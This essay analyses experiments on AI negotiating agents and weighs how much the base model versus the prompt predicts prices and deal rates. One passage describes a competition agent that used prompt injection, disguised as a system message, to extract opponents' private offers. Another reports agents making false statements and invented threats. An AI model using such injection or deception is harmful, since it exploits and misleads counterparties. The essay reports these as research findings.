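People who negotiated the original sale settled at a median of $230,000, the midpoint, with or without messages. GPT-4o-mini gave the buyer almost the entire gain in every setting, so knowing the model would have been enough to predict the price well. For GPT-4.1-mini, the price also depended on whether the house details were included. In all six scenarios, its median was $225,000 without them and at least $230,000 with them. A forecaster who had studied it only without the details would have expected the buyer to take the entire gain, but with them the seller got half or more.

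GPT-4.1-nano settled slightly below the midpoint in the original sale but well above it in all six scenarios. Its position relative to the other models was much steadier, since its median price was the highest, or tied for the highest, in all 14 settings. Of the four targets of prediction, the comparison between models therefore stayed consistent across settings, while the average price did not.

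Bargaining position had surprisingly little effect on price. With the house details, strong and weak sellers got the same median price from GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4.1-nano. On o4-mini the weak seller did better, getting $235,000 against the strong seller's $226,300. A human forecaster who made the natural assumption that a desperate seller would accept less would have been wrong about all four models.

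The prompts may explain part of the lean towards buyers. The published buyer prompts give $225,000, which is also the seller's minimum, as the target price, so a buyer that opened with that offer was doing what its prompt suggested. Shah and colleagues instead treat these opening offers as a failure to judge the range of possible prices. The shared target price can't explain the differences between models.

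GPT-4o-mini is the only model that appears in all three studies, and the side it favors varies. In the house sale, it gave nearly the whole gain to the buyer. In the contract game with messages, it gave 60% to the seller. Among the sellers Zhu and colleagues tested, it earned the highest profit rate on completed deals. Arithmetic may explain some of the difference. Buyers in the contract game must estimate revenue under uncertain demand, and GPT-4o-mini's buyers accepted a loss in 34% of their agreements, while a house buyer only has to compare an offer with a stated limit. A seller who relied on the house-sale results would have wrongly expected GPT-4o-mini to favor the buyer in the contract game.

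### How much patience explains

Liang and Xu call patience the strongest single driver of how the agents divide the gain, accounting for 90% of the explained variance. The deployer sets patience in the prompt, but the calculation behind the 90% figure doesn't support the conclusion that instructions matter far more than the model.

The analysis included four factors: the level of demand, which side moved first, patience, and the model's tier. It left out the provider and the individual model. Tier is a poor proxy for either, since the flagship tier combines GPT-5.2's 38% with Qwen3-Max's 91%. The four factors together explained only 15.4% of the variance in the buyer's share. Patience contributed 13.8 of those 15.4 percentage points, so the 90% figure is its share of the explained variance.

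Differences between the nine models make up about 20% of the variance across all agreements, and differences between the four pairs of patience settings make up about 10%. These are rough estimates from the published averages, and they include the loss-making agreements that Liang and Xu excluded from their own calculation. Qwen3-Max alone accounts for nearly two thirds of the models' 20%, so a study without it would have found a much smaller share for the models.

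The contribution of patience depends just as much on the settings the researchers chose, which ranged from 0.4 to 0.9. At 0.4, a deal worth $100 in the first round is worth $40 in the second and $16 in the third, which is an extreme penalty for delay.

| Buyer's patience | Seller's patience | Buyer's average share |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 70.9% |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 51.5% |
| 0.7 | 0.9 | 51.3% |
| 0.4 | 0.9 | 40.2% |

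Lowering the buyer's patience from 0.9 to 0.7 had almost no effect, although the game-theoretic benchmark predicts that the buyer's share will fall to about 25%. If Liang and Xu had tested only those two values, they would have concluded that the buyer's patience hardly matters. Each agent also knew the other's patience, and Liang and Xu did not test whether patience has the same effect when the other side can't see it.

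The same instruction can help one model and hurt another. When a principal whose real patience was 0.9 wrote 0.7 in the prompt, the average payoff rose by 234 units for buyers on GPT-5-mini and by 278 for those on GPT-4o-mini. Buyers on GPT-5.2 and the three Gemini models did best with the true figure. Predicting a prompt's effect therefore also requires knowing the model.

### Why role and opponent matter

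Qwen3-Max's 91% could come from a tough buyer or a soft seller, and self-play can't show which. Liang and Xu therefore paired the three flagships with one another in both roles, in 1,440 further negotiations. Together with the self-play results, these give the buyer's average share in every combination.

| Seller | Buyer: GPT-5.2 | Buyer: Gemini-3-Pro | Buyer: Qwen3-Max |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 37.9% | 54.3% | 59.1% |
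| Gemini-3-Pro | 43.0% | 53.9% | 61.2% |
| Qwen3-Max | 66.4% | 79.0% | 91.4% |

Qwen3-Max is a tough buyer and a very soft seller. When two models swap roles, the buyer's share changes by 7 points for GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-Max, 11 for GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3-Pro, and 18 for Gemini-3-Pro and Qwen3-Max.

Liang and Xu describe Gemini-3-Pro as the strongest model in mixed pairings. It averaged a 67% share as a buyer, compared with 60% for Qwen3-Max and 55% for GPT-5.2. But the averages cover different sellers. Gemini-3-Pro's includes purchases from Qwen3-Max, the softest seller of the three, while Qwen3-Max's does not. Against each of the three sellers, Qwen3-Max won a larger share than Gemini-3-Pro, though it always needed more rounds.

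Liang and Xu also conclude that bargaining power is "relational, not intrinsic", because a model's results depend on its opponent. In the table, this dependence appears fairly regular. Replacing a GPT-5.2 buyer with Qwen3-Max adds 21 points when GPT-5.2 is selling, 18 when Gemini-3-Pro is, and 25 when Qwen3-Max is. A forecaster could use this regularity to estimate the result of an untested pairing. For example, the three other results that involve only GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-Max give an estimate of 59.1 + 66.4 − 37.9 = 87.6% for Qwen3-Max against itself, compared with an actual result of 91.4%.

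The method is less accurate for two OpenAI models. A GPT-5.2 seller gave up 37.9% to a GPT-5.2 buyer and 35.2% to a GPT-5-mini buyer, while a GPT-5-mini seller gave up 41.9% to a GPT-5-mini buyer. By the same sum, GPT-5.2 should win 44.6% when buying from GPT-5-mini, but it won 52.3%. That error of almost eight points is about as large as some of the differences between models that the forecaster is trying to predict.

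Capability is a reasonable guide to how well a model negotiates compared with others in its family. GPT-5.2 did better than GPT-5-mini in both roles, and Zhu and colleagues found that larger versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 generally got better prices than smaller ones, whether buying or selling. Liang and Xu note that Anthropic's Project Deal also encourages the expectation that more capable models will do better. That expectation fails across families, where the highly capable Qwen3-Max sells worse than either rival. Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (2026) announces another comparison, of five leading models, but does not name them or the winner.

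Zhu and colleagues found that the seller's model affects the price far more than the buyer's. With GPT-3.5 selling, the choice of buyer changed the average discount from the retail price by at most 2.6 percentage points. With GPT-3.5 buying, the choice of seller changed it by up to 14.9 points. GPT-3.5 was the weakest negotiator of the nine models, so the gap may differ against a stronger opponent. In Liang and Xu's table, the seller's model matters only somewhat more than the buyer's. Changing the seller can alter the buyer's share by 25 to 32 points, depending on the buyer, and changing the buyer can alter it by 18 to 25.

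A forecaster has to predict whether there will be a deal as well as its price. Nearly every contract negotiation ended in a deal, but the sellers in Zhu and colleagues' study differed widely in how often they sold. GPT-4o-mini had the highest profit rate per sale but failed to complete many sales, while GPT-3.5 and the two Qwen2.5 models sold more often at low profit rates. GPT-4.1 balanced profit rate and number of sales well enough to earn 13 times as much in total as GPT-3.5. A buyer that meets a GPT-4o-mini seller should therefore expect a high price if they agree, and a considerable chance that they won't.

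Someone who knows only that an agent runs on Gemini-3-Pro could expect its average share to be anywhere from 39% (when it sells to Qwen3-Max) to 79% (when it buys from Qwen3-Max). Knowing that the agent is the buyer narrows the range to between 54% and 79%. Knowing the opponent's model as well narrows it to a single figure, though that figure is still an average over both levels of demand and all four pairs of patience settings.

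## Experiments that keep the model and change the instructions

Other experiments give one model many different prompts, which shows how much a seller misses by knowing only the model. The largest was a competition that MIT held in February 2025, which Walsh describes for a general audience in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*.

### The MIT competition

In *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues had 278 people write prompts for negotiating agents. All the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini at a temperature of 0.2. In a preliminary round, 254 agents haggled over a used table. In the final round, 197 agents negotiated the price of a used chair, an employment contract and a rental contract. In each exercise, every agent faced every other agent twice, once in each role (such as landlord and tenant), for 180,098 negotiations in total across both rounds.

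Participants wrote only the last part of each system prompt, and their text had to work in any role. The prompt opened with an instruction to behave as "a clean slate" that had never learned anything about negotiation, then gave the agent's role and the facts of the case. In the furniture sales, the facts included a fallback, such as a store that would buy or sell the same item at a stated price. Two sellers of the chair therefore had the same facts and the same fallback, and differed only in the participants' instructions on how to negotiate and what to care about.

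The table gives each agent's average result across all its opponents. In the furniture sales, an agent earns the amount by which the price beats its fallback, or nothing if there is no deal. In the contracts, it earns points for favorable terms, or 500 points if there is no deal.

| | Table | Chair | Employment | Rental |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deal rate, average agent | 75% | 68% | 69% | 63% |
| Deal rate, lowest and highest | 9% and 96% | 40% and 86% | 44% and 84% | 39% and 87% |
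| Earnings, average agent | $37 | $28 | 1,634 points | 1,900 points |
| Earnings, lowest and highest | $3 and $61 | $10 and $49 | 1,258 and 1,882 points | 1,378 and 2,460 points |

These gaps are large for agents that share a model, but most agents were much closer together than the extremes. In the chair sale, the standard deviation of the agents' average earnings was less than $5.

### Warm and dominant prompts

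MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes two prompts. "The Art of the Deal" told its agent to use "ruthless tactics" and to care only about winning. Other agents routinely walked away from it, so it had trouble earning anything. "Therapist 2.0" told its agent to build rapport above all, and then to use what it had learned to get "every drop of value" out of the deal. That agent reached deals and did well for itself.

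To test whether this pattern was general, Vaccaro and colleagues had GPT-4.5 score every prompt from 0 to 100 for warmth and for dominance. One of the researchers also rated a fifth of the prompts, and those ratings agreed well with GPT-4.5's. Agents with warmer prompts reached more deals in all four scenarios and earned more overall. In the rental negotiations, agents whose prompts scored 50 points higher for warmth tended to earn about 226 more points, or 12% of average earnings.

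The advantage of warmth came entirely from avoiding failed negotiations. Among rental negotiations that ended in a deal, agents with 50 more points of warmth earned about 90 fewer points. In completed deals, agents with 50 more points of dominance earned about $4 more in the chair sale and 28 more points in the employment contract, but dominance made no clear difference to earnings from the table or the rental contract.

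The participants chose how warm to make their prompts, so warm prompts may also have differed in other ways, such as how carefully the participants tested them. Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, told Walsh that warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives, because that side may keep negotiating however badly the other behaves. A warm prompt might therefore help a buyer's agent little if the seller has to sell the bicycle today.

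### Predicting one negotiation from the prompt

Warmth and dominance together explain at most 1% of the variance in what an agent earned in a single negotiation. A prompt contains much more than these two qualities, so it might still predict earnings well. Without knowing the role or the opponent, the best prediction one could make from an agent's prompt is that agent's average earnings. The published figures make it possible to estimate how much knowing this average would help.

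Differences between the agents' averages account for only about 2% of the variance in earnings in the table and chair sales, 1% in the employment contract and 3% in the rental contract. In the table sale, an agent's earnings in one negotiation typically differed from the overall average by about $59. Using that agent's own average as the prediction instead would reduce the typical error by about 50 cents.

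The competition's organizers ran into the same problem when they planned the tournament. They used results from the preliminary round to simulate competitions of different sizes and find how many negotiations each agent needed for the same prompt to win at least 95% of the time. Each agent needed 100 to 200, so the differences between prompts are real but emerge only over many deals.

One side's prompt is also a poor predictor of whether there will be a deal. In the chair sale, a forecaster who always predicts a deal is right 68% of the time. Knowing which of the 197 prompts an agent has would change that prediction only for the few agents that reached a deal less than half the time, so accuracy would hardly improve. The prompt mattered more in the preliminary round, where it explains roughly 12% of the variance in whether the two sides agreed on a price for the table, compared with 2% to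 4% in the final round. Some of the first attempts at a prompt were evidently very poor, since one agent reached a deal only 9% of the time.

The rest of the variance includes the effects of the opponent's prompt and of the interaction between the two prompts, so it is not all due to chance. It also includes the effect of the role, because each agent's average covers its negotiations as both buyer and seller. If GPT-4o-mini generally negotiated prices that favored sellers, a forecaster who knew the model and the role could predict part of the variance that looks unexplained here.

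There is indirect evidence of one such habit, accepting deals worse than the fallback option. In completed table sales, the two sides together gained about $100 over their fallback options. If every agent had refused prices worse than its fallback, each side would have gained between $0 and $100, and the standard deviation of these gains could not have exceeded $50. It was about $63, so at least some agents must have accepted a worse price than the store offered. GPT-4o-mini agents likewise often accepted losing contracts in Liang and Xu's experiment.

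The competition is an imperfect guide to how much prompts matter in real trade. Vaccaro and colleagues chose GPT-4o-mini and a low temperature partly because these agents followed prompts most faithfully in pilot tests, and the "clean slate" instruction made them follow prompts even more closely. A deployer who leaves out that instruction would probably see more of the model's default behavior. On the other hand, participants could not change the facts or the fallback options. Real principals have different budgets and alternatives, so their agents' prompts differ in ways that the competition kept constant.

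### When the author of the prompt matters

*Agentic Interactions* (2026), presented by the economist Alex Imas, describes an experiment that is closer to a market. People wrote instructions for agents that bought or sold on their behalf, and the researchers compared the results with negotiations between people in the same setting. The agents' results varied at least as much as those of the human negotiators, whereas they should have varied less if sharing technology made agents behave alike.

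The researchers also matched each agent with different counterparties to separate the influence of its author from the luck of meeting an easy opponent. They found that the author matters as much as shared information or code, and often more. This is compatible with the MIT competition, where prompts explain a small share of single outcomes, because an author can matter more than other known factors and still leave most of the outcome of any one deal unexplained.

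The gender and personality of the people who wrote the prompts helped predict how their agents performed, although the agents had no access to this information. A forecaster could therefore learn something about an unseen prompt from knowing who wrote it. On a marketplace such as Xianyu, a seller may have a buyer's profile and trading history but will never see the buyer's system prompt.

However, a forecaster can't assume that an agent will bargain as its principal would. Some differences between groups of people reversed when the same people delegated the task to agents. People also varied in what *Agentic Interactions* calls "machine fluency", the ability to write instructions that make an agent pursue what the person writing them wants. A tough negotiator who writes vague instructions may end up with an agent that concedes easily.

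### Goals, limits and information

An author's prompt may set the agent's goals and limits, give it information, create a persona, or just word the same instruction differently. Considering these separately helps because a forecaster can guess some much more easily than others.

Goals are usually easy to guess from the setting. A buyer's agent will almost certainly have instructions to pay as little as possible. The buyer's price limit is harder to guess, since the seller has to estimate it from market prices and the agent's behavior. Urgency is also hard to guess, because a real seller wouldn't normally know how urgently the buyer wants a bicycle. Yet prompted patience shifted the split considerably in Liang and Xu's experiment.

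Information that both sides can look up is easier to anticipate. For example, a seller can assume that a well-prepared buyer's agent knows what similar bicycles cost. The seller would still need to know the base model to predict how the agent will use this information. In Shah and colleagues' house sale, such information raised GPT-4.1-mini's prices but barely changed GPT-4o-mini's.

One competitor at MIT found a way to extract opponents' private information, which is the most valuable kind to the other side. The competitor's agent, "Inject+Voss", sent opponents a message disguised as a system instruction, a trick security researchers call prompt injection. In it, the agent asked them to list three offers, from their opening offer to their best and final one, and promised that the answers "will not be visible to me". When an opponent later proposed something worse than it had revealed, the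 agent used a technique from the negotiation coach Chris Voss and asked how it was supposed to accept that.

Inject+Voss was among the best agents at claiming value, although its opponents had nearly 200 different prompts. Those opponents all ran on GPT-4o-mini with the same standard opening instructions. The weakness it exploited therefore probably came from the model, or from the model combined with that opening, rather than from any participant's prompt. A seller who knew that a buyer's agent ran on GPT-4o-mini could discover the weakness by testing a copy of the model, without guessing the buyer's prompt. However, Inject+Voss ranked in the bottom 12% for how satisfied it left its opponents, which counted towards the competition's overall ranking.

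### A user who stays in the conversation

Most experiments give the agent its instructions once and let it negotiate alone. A real user might check in, answer questions and approve the final deal. Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, tested whether this changes the result. They used seven negotiation games and eight recent models, with the same model on both sides of each game. In one condition, both agents received their users' preferences in the prompt. In the other, one agent had to get its user's preferences through a private channel, with GPT-5.6 Terra playing the user. They ran each combination of game, model and condition 100 times.

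The agent with a user present earned 13.7% more on average. The table shows the change in each game and the models with the smallest and largest changes.

| Game | Average change | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of one good | +35.8% | GPT-5.6 Terra, +24.9% | GPT-5.6 Luna, +43.8% |
| Division of $100 | +25.9% | Claude Sonnet 5, +17.0% | Qwen3.8 Flash, +32.6% |
| Engineer's pay and contract length | +19.2% | Claude Sonnet 5, −22.9% | Claude Haiku 4.5, +37.9% |
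| Bicycle sale | +12.4% | Claude Sonnet 5, −0.6% | Claude Haiku 4.5, +20.1% |
| Car sale | +1.4% | GPT-5.6 Luna, −2.8% | Qwen3.8 Flash, +11.7% |
| Campers' supplies | +1.0% | Claude Sonnet 5, −5.3% | Qwen3.8 Flash, +5.2% |
| Books, hats and balls | −0.7% | DeepSeek V4 Flash, −5.2% | GPT-5.6 Luna, +4.4% |

In the first two games, all eight models earned more with a user present, so a forecaster could predict the direction of the effect without knowing the model. In the bicycle sale, the effect depended on the model. A user's involvement raised Claude Haiku 4.5's earnings by a fifth but made almost no difference to Claude Sonnet 5's. The two models differed even more in the engineer's contract, where adding a user helped one and hurt the other.

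Most of the gain depends on what the user tells the agent. When the user sent only stock replies such as "I'll leave it to you", the gain disappeared. When the user took part in the initial consultation and then became passive, the agent earned 7.0% more, about half the full effect. Agents with an active user also made more extreme opening offers on average, though in the game with books, hats and balls their opening offers were more modest.

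The user's presence also affected how honest the agents were. Pan and colleagues used another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to check the transcripts for false or misleading statements, unfounded claims of urgency and promises outside the scope of the negotiation. Such behavior towards the other side roughly doubled when a user was present, even a passive one, and it did not correlate with earnings. It includes threats to turn to alternative deals that do not exist, so a bicycle seller should be more skeptical of such a threat if the buyer is supervising the agent. But the seller can't see the private channel, so they may not know whether anyone is supervising.

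### Personas

Some prompts describe a character instead of a negotiating strategy. In *When Artificial Minds Negotiate*, Ferraz, Olah and colleagues (2025) gave 17 open models five increasingly selfish personas. The least selfish begins "You rarely act in ways that harm others", and the most selfish begins "You ruthlessly pursue your own interests". The agents then played a simple version of the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide €40 and both get nothing if the other rejects the proposal.

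The proposers could offer an equal split or keep €32 and offer €8. The share who chose the equal split fell from 91% with the least selfish persona to 17% with the most selfish. The responders always received the €8 offer and accepted it between 75% and 92% of the time, whatever their persona.

In these results, how much it helps to know the persona depends on the decision. Suppose a proposer is equally likely to have the least selfish persona or the most selfish one. A forecaster who doesn't know which it has will predict an equal split and be right 54% of the time, while one who knows will be right 87% of the time. For responders, the best prediction is acceptance under all five personas, so knowing the persona doesn't improve accuracy.

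Ferraz and colleagues attribute the difference to incentives. A responder who rejects the offer gives up €8 for certain, so personality has little influence on the decision, whereas a proposer has no clearly best offer to make. By the same logic, a bicycle buyer's persona should matter less when the agent replies to a final offer than when it chooses its own opening bid.

The large effect on proposers is partly due to how directly the personas address the choice. The least selfish persona includes the sentence "You prioritize fairness and cooperation over personal gain", which nearly tells the agent to pick the equal split. The cowboy persona in Project Deal contained no such hint about price. The proposers also had only two offers to choose from, so the experiment can't show whether a selfish persona would make an agent slightly greedier or much greedier in free bargaining.

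The percentages are averages over all 17 models, which differed substantially. Some went to extremes or hardly varied their behavior. A forecaster who obtained the persona would therefore still need to know how the particular model reacts to it. Raising the temperature from 0.2 to 0.8 had very little effect.

### Wording that shouldn't matter

Two deployers can word the same instruction differently, or one can make a typo. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) measured how sensitive models are to such changes in *Brittlebench*. They altered questions from well-known tests without changing the correct answers, then compared the models' accuracy before and after. The tests cover knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming, but not negotiation.

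The table shows how many points of accuracy three of the models lost under the most harmful change of each type, averaged over six multiple-choice tests. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning.

| Change | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typos, spacing and other word-level errors | 6.5 | 9.3 | 9.4 |
| Extra characters before or after the text | 1.9 | 0.8 | 21.6 |
| Added personas, emotional phrases or explanations | 1.6 | 4.8 | 14.8 |
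| Paraphrases | 0.4 | 5.7 | 0.0 |

The last row matters most to a seller who runs a copy of the buyer's agent, because even if the seller correctly guesses the buyer's $60 limit, the wording of the imitation prompt will differ from the original. This difference seems unlikely to matter much for Claude Opus 4.5 and might matter more for GPT-5. The paraphrases may have been unusually easy, though, because GPT-4o wrote them, and models may handle another model's tidy phrasing more easily than a person's.

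Average accuracy can also hide changes that cancel out, for instance if a new wording corrects one answer and spoils another. Romanou and colleagues therefore divided the variance in correctness into two parts. For a question *D* and a wording *P*, with *Y* equal to 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one,

Var(Y) = Var_D(E_P[Y | D]) + E_D[Var_P(Y | D)]

The first term measures how much questions differ in difficulty. The second measures how much the answer to the same question changes with the wording, and for some models it makes up to half of the total.

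A model can be easy to predict even when wording accounts for that much of the variance in its answers. For example, a model could answer 90% of questions correctly in every wording, and the other 10% correctly in half of the wordings. The total variance would be 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475, and wording would contribute 0.10 × 0.25 = 0.025, or about 53% of it. Yet a forecaster who always predicted a correct answer would be right 95% of the time. Romanou and colleagues also treat their estimate as an upper limit, because they ran each version of a question only once and could not separate the effect of wording from random variation between runs.

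An agent's choices in a negotiation could be more sensitive to wording than its answers to test questions, because one different reply can change the rest of the negotiation. They could also be less sensitive where the instructions are clear. A capable agent with a $60 limit should refuse to pay $95 for a bicycle however its principal phrased the limit, but whether it counters at $55 or $58 might well depend on a small difference in wording.

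### What a forecaster can infer without seeing the prompt

*Agentic markets*, an article about AI agents in commerce, warns that the agents' performance depends strongly on prompting and other details of implementation. Knowing the base model may still help predict their choices, but an experiment that gives every agent the same model can't measure how much the model matters. Running the MIT competition's 197 final prompts on GPT-5.2 might have changed the deal rates more than any participant's rewriting did, or might have changed them very little.

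A forecaster who doesn't know the exact prompt can also average over a sample of likely ones. Someone who had seen only the overall results of the chair sale could have predicted a new participant's deal rate in that tournament with a typical error of about nine percentage points.

The sample of prompts has to be up to date, because people change their prompts when they see the results. In the MIT competition, 157 people entered both rounds. After learning how their first agents had performed, they made their prompts less warm and more dominant on average, even though warmth was associated with higher earnings. A forecaster who relied on the first round's prompts would have expected the second round's agents to be friendlier than they were.

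The conversation gives some clues to the hidden prompt. In the MIT competition, agents with warm prompts thanked their opponents more and asked more questions. But warmth and dominance together explained only 8% of the variance in expressions of thanks and 6% in questions. A polite message from a buyer's agent is therefore weak evidence that its prompt is warm, since GPT-4o-mini often sounds polite without a warm prompt. The seller would have to compare the message with what the same model writes under a neutral prompt.

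A seller who runs a copy of the buyer's agent won't know some parts of its prompt and has to decide which of them to vary. The seller can't guess the exact wording, but testing a few paraphrases of each prompt will show whether the model is sensitive to it. Tone had modest effects on earnings in the MIT competition. Most of the runs should vary the buyer's price limit, because changing it can turn an acceptance into a refusal.

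## Studies that change both the model and the instructions

An experiment has to vary both the model and the instructions to compare their influence. Anthropic has run two such experiments with its employees.

### Four markets with the same goods

Project Deal, in which Claude agents traded the belongings of 69 Anthropic employees, ran four markets at the same time. Each employee's agent took part in all four, with the same goods to sell, the same instructions and the same $100 to spend. In two markets, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's most capable model. In the other two, each employee had a 50% chance of getting an agent that ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. The employees later exchanged goods as agreed in one of the all-Opus markets. When they answered a survey about the results, they didn't know which market was real or how the four differed.

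The same items were on sale in every market, so Anthropic could compare their prices under different models. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These differences are substantial, since the mean price was $20.05 and the median was $12. If the model had no effect, chance would produce differences this large about 3% of the time for sellers and 1.5% of the time for buyers.

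One of these items was the folding bike, which an Opus agent sold for $65 in one market and a Haiku agent sold to the same buyer for $38 in another. A lab-grown ruby went for $65 with an Opus seller and $35 with a Haiku seller. Much of the ruby's price gap was already in the asking prices. Opus asked for $60 and several interested buyers bid the price up, while Haiku asked for $40 and let a buyer talk it down. Both gaps are about ten times the average effect, and the model may not explain all of either one, since two Opus agents could also have sold the bike at different prices in two markets.

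The model had a larger effect on how much an agent traded. Opus agents completed about two more deals each than Haiku agents, and the average agent took part in fewer than six deals per market. However, giving every agent Opus doesn't seem to have increased total trade. The real market, where every agent ran on Opus, ended with 186 deals, while the other three averaged about 199. In the mixed markets, Opus agents may have made deals that Haiku agents would otherwise have made. If so, predicting how many deals an Opus agent will complete would require knowing which models its competitors run on.

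Anthropic also warns that the price effects may partly reflect which deals took place. It assigned the models at random, but the agents chose their own trading partners. If Opus agents were better at finding promising partners, the $2.68 and $2.45 effects overstate how much better they haggled.

The employees didn't seem to notice the difference. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a split that coin flips would often produce. They rated the fairness of deals by Opus agents 4.05 on average and deals by Haiku agents 4.06, on a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides. Someone who sees only a few of an agent's deals would probably struggle to identify its model.

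### Aggressive instructions

Some employees had asked for a tough negotiator. One told Claude to "negotiate hard and lowball at first". Anthropic had Claude read all the interviews and label each employee's instructions as aggressive or not. Aggressive instructions had no statistically significant effect on the chance of a sale, the seller's price or the buyer's price. Anthropic concluded that the quality of the model mattered much more than aggressive instructions.

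The agents could follow instructions about style. The one with the cowboy persona kept it up across many listings, including one for a plush dog. Someone who had read its prompt could have predicted its style almost perfectly but would have learned little about its prices.

A non-significant result doesn't prove that the instructions had no effect, so the table gives 95% intervals alongside the published estimates for the model and for aggressive instructions. The intervals, calculated here from the published p-values, show roughly which true effects are compatible with the data.

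| Effect | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Opus instead of Haiku, buyer's price | −$2.45 | −$4.40 to −$0.50 |
| Aggressive instructions, buyer's price | +$0.56 | −$3.30 to +$4.50 |
| Opus instead of Haiku, chance that an item sells | +6.6 points | −0.2 to +13.5 points |
| Aggressive instructions, chance that an item sells | +5.2 points | −7.7 to +18.1 points |

The experiment might well have missed a saving of $3 per item for buyers given aggressive instructions, even though that would be more than the estimated saving from Opus. The estimated effects of instructions and Opus on the chance of a sale are almost the same size. The main difference is that the estimate for instructions is about half as precise.

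The design explains much of that imprecision. An employee's agent could run on Opus in one market and Haiku in another, so Anthropic could measure the model's effect on the same person and the same goods. But each employee's instructions were the same in all four markets, so measuring the effect of aggression meant comparing different people, who owned different things and had chosen their own instructions. The yes-or-no label for aggression also grouped people who wanted a low first bid with people who wanted the agent never to make concessions.

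It is also unclear whether a seller's asking price should count as an instruction. Items from aggressive sellers sold for roughly $6 more, over twice the effect of having Opus. But these sellers had also named asking prices in their interviews that were about $26 higher on average. Once Anthropic accounted for this, the difference shrank to about $1 and was not significant.

That adjustment makes sense for a study of tone. But someone predicting the price should keep the asking price in the forecast, because it is part of what the principal told the agent. The asking price may also reflect the quality of the goods, since people with better things to sell would ask for more. In that case, a buyer could learn much of the same information from the listing without seeing the seller's prompt.

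### How well the model predicts a price

An effect of $2.68 is large for a $12 item, but prices in Project Deal varied by much more than that. One agent offered $3 for 19 ping-pong balls, and the bike sold for $65.

The published figures put a limit on how much of this variation the models can explain. The standard deviation of any set of numbers is at least as large as the gap between its mean and its median. For Project Deal, that makes it at least $20.05 − $12.00 = $8.05, and the variance at least 64.8. If half the sellers and half the buyers use each model, and the two sides' models are unrelated, the models contribute

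0.25 × 2.68² + 0.25 × 2.45² ≈ 3.3

to the variance. Knowing both models would therefore explain about 5% of the variance in prices at most. The true share is probably much lower. If the standard deviation were $20, it would be under 1%, and knowing both models would reduce the typical error of a forecast by only about eight cents.

The item and the limits its owner sets predict the price much better than the model does. Once a forecaster knows these, the model becomes more useful. Anthropic found 44 items that sold in both mixed markets, with an Opus seller in one and a Haiku seller in the other. Opus got $3.64 more on average, but the published p-value suggests that the gap had a standard deviation of about $9 across items. If the gaps followed a bell curve, Opus would get the higher price for about two-thirds of items.

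Using an item's price with a Haiku seller to predict its price with an Opus seller would give a typical error of about $9.80. Adding $3.64, the average price difference between the two, would reduce the error to about $9.10. The model's effect is real and worth including in the forecast, but most of the uncertainty about the Opus seller's price remains.

The average prices for different pairings of models are harder to interpret. Opus sellers received a mean price of $24.18 from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers. This $5.55 gap is more than twice the $2.45 effect that Anthropic estimates for the buyer's model, but part of it may come from differences in the goods, because the averages don't adjust for what each pairing traded.

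### Project Swap

In September 2026 Anthropic published *Project Swap*, a more controlled sequel. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and spent about five minutes telling Claude what they liked to read. Their agents then pitched and haggled on a trading floor to try to get everyone a book they would enjoy. Afterwards the researchers re-ran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. The choice of model again affected the negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did.

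This is better evidence for the ranking than Project Deal's. The researchers themselves changed the instructions, so they didn't have to compare employees who had asked for different things, and the reruns averaged out much of the luck of a single market. The ranking still depends on which models and instructions they chose to compare.

What an agent knew about the participant it represented also mattered. Each participant ranked ten books, and the agent's ranking put a pair of books in the same order as the participant's 61% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Anthropic calls this surprisingly good for such a short conversation, but found that the market fell short mostly because the agents lacked information about the participants, rather than because they traded badly.

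An agent pursues the preferences it has picked up, which may differ from its principal's real ones. Suppose a participant loves crime novels but mentions only history in the five-minute chat. The agent probably wouldn't go after the crime novels, though a close friend of the participant would expect it to. Knowing what the participant said in the chat would be more useful for predicting the agent than knowing the participant well.

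### How variance shares depend on the range tested

"The model matters more than the instructions" usually means that differences between models explain more of the variance in results than differences between instructions do. The model's share of the variance depends as much on how different the instructions are as on how different the models are.

Suppose a researcher measures the price of a used bicycle. Half the sellers run on a model that sets the price $5 above the average, and half on one that sets it $5 below. An instruction about tone raises or lowers the price by $2, and chance typically moves it by $4. The variance from each influence is the square of its amount, which gives 25, 4 and 16. If the influences are independent, these add up to 45, and the model accounts for 25/45, or 56%, of the variance in price.

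The researcher then repeats the experiment, but varies the sellers' minimum prices instead of their tone. This raises or lowers the price by $10, so the variance due to instructions rises from 4 to 100 and the total variance becomes 141.

| Source | Variance when tone differs | Share | Variance when minimum prices differ | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 25 | 56% | 25 | 18% |
| Instructions | 4 | 9% | 100 | 71% |
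| Chance | 16 | 36% | 16 | 11% |

Both experiments use the same two models, and the gap between the models is $10 in each. But the first experiment would suggest that the model matters about six times as much as the instructions, while the second would suggest that the instructions matter four times as much as the model.

The benefit of knowing the model also differs between the two experiments. Knowing it reduces the typical error from about $6.70 (√45) to $4.50 (√20) in the first experiment, and from about $11.90 (√141) to $10.80 (√116) in the second.

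The choice of models can change the shares just as easily. If the two models in the first experiment moved the price by only $1 in either direction, the model's share would fall from 56% to 5%. Project Deal compared Anthropic's most capable model with its smallest, so it was likely to find a large difference. Two successive versions of Opus would probably have differed less. Liang and Xu's finding about patience has the same limitation.

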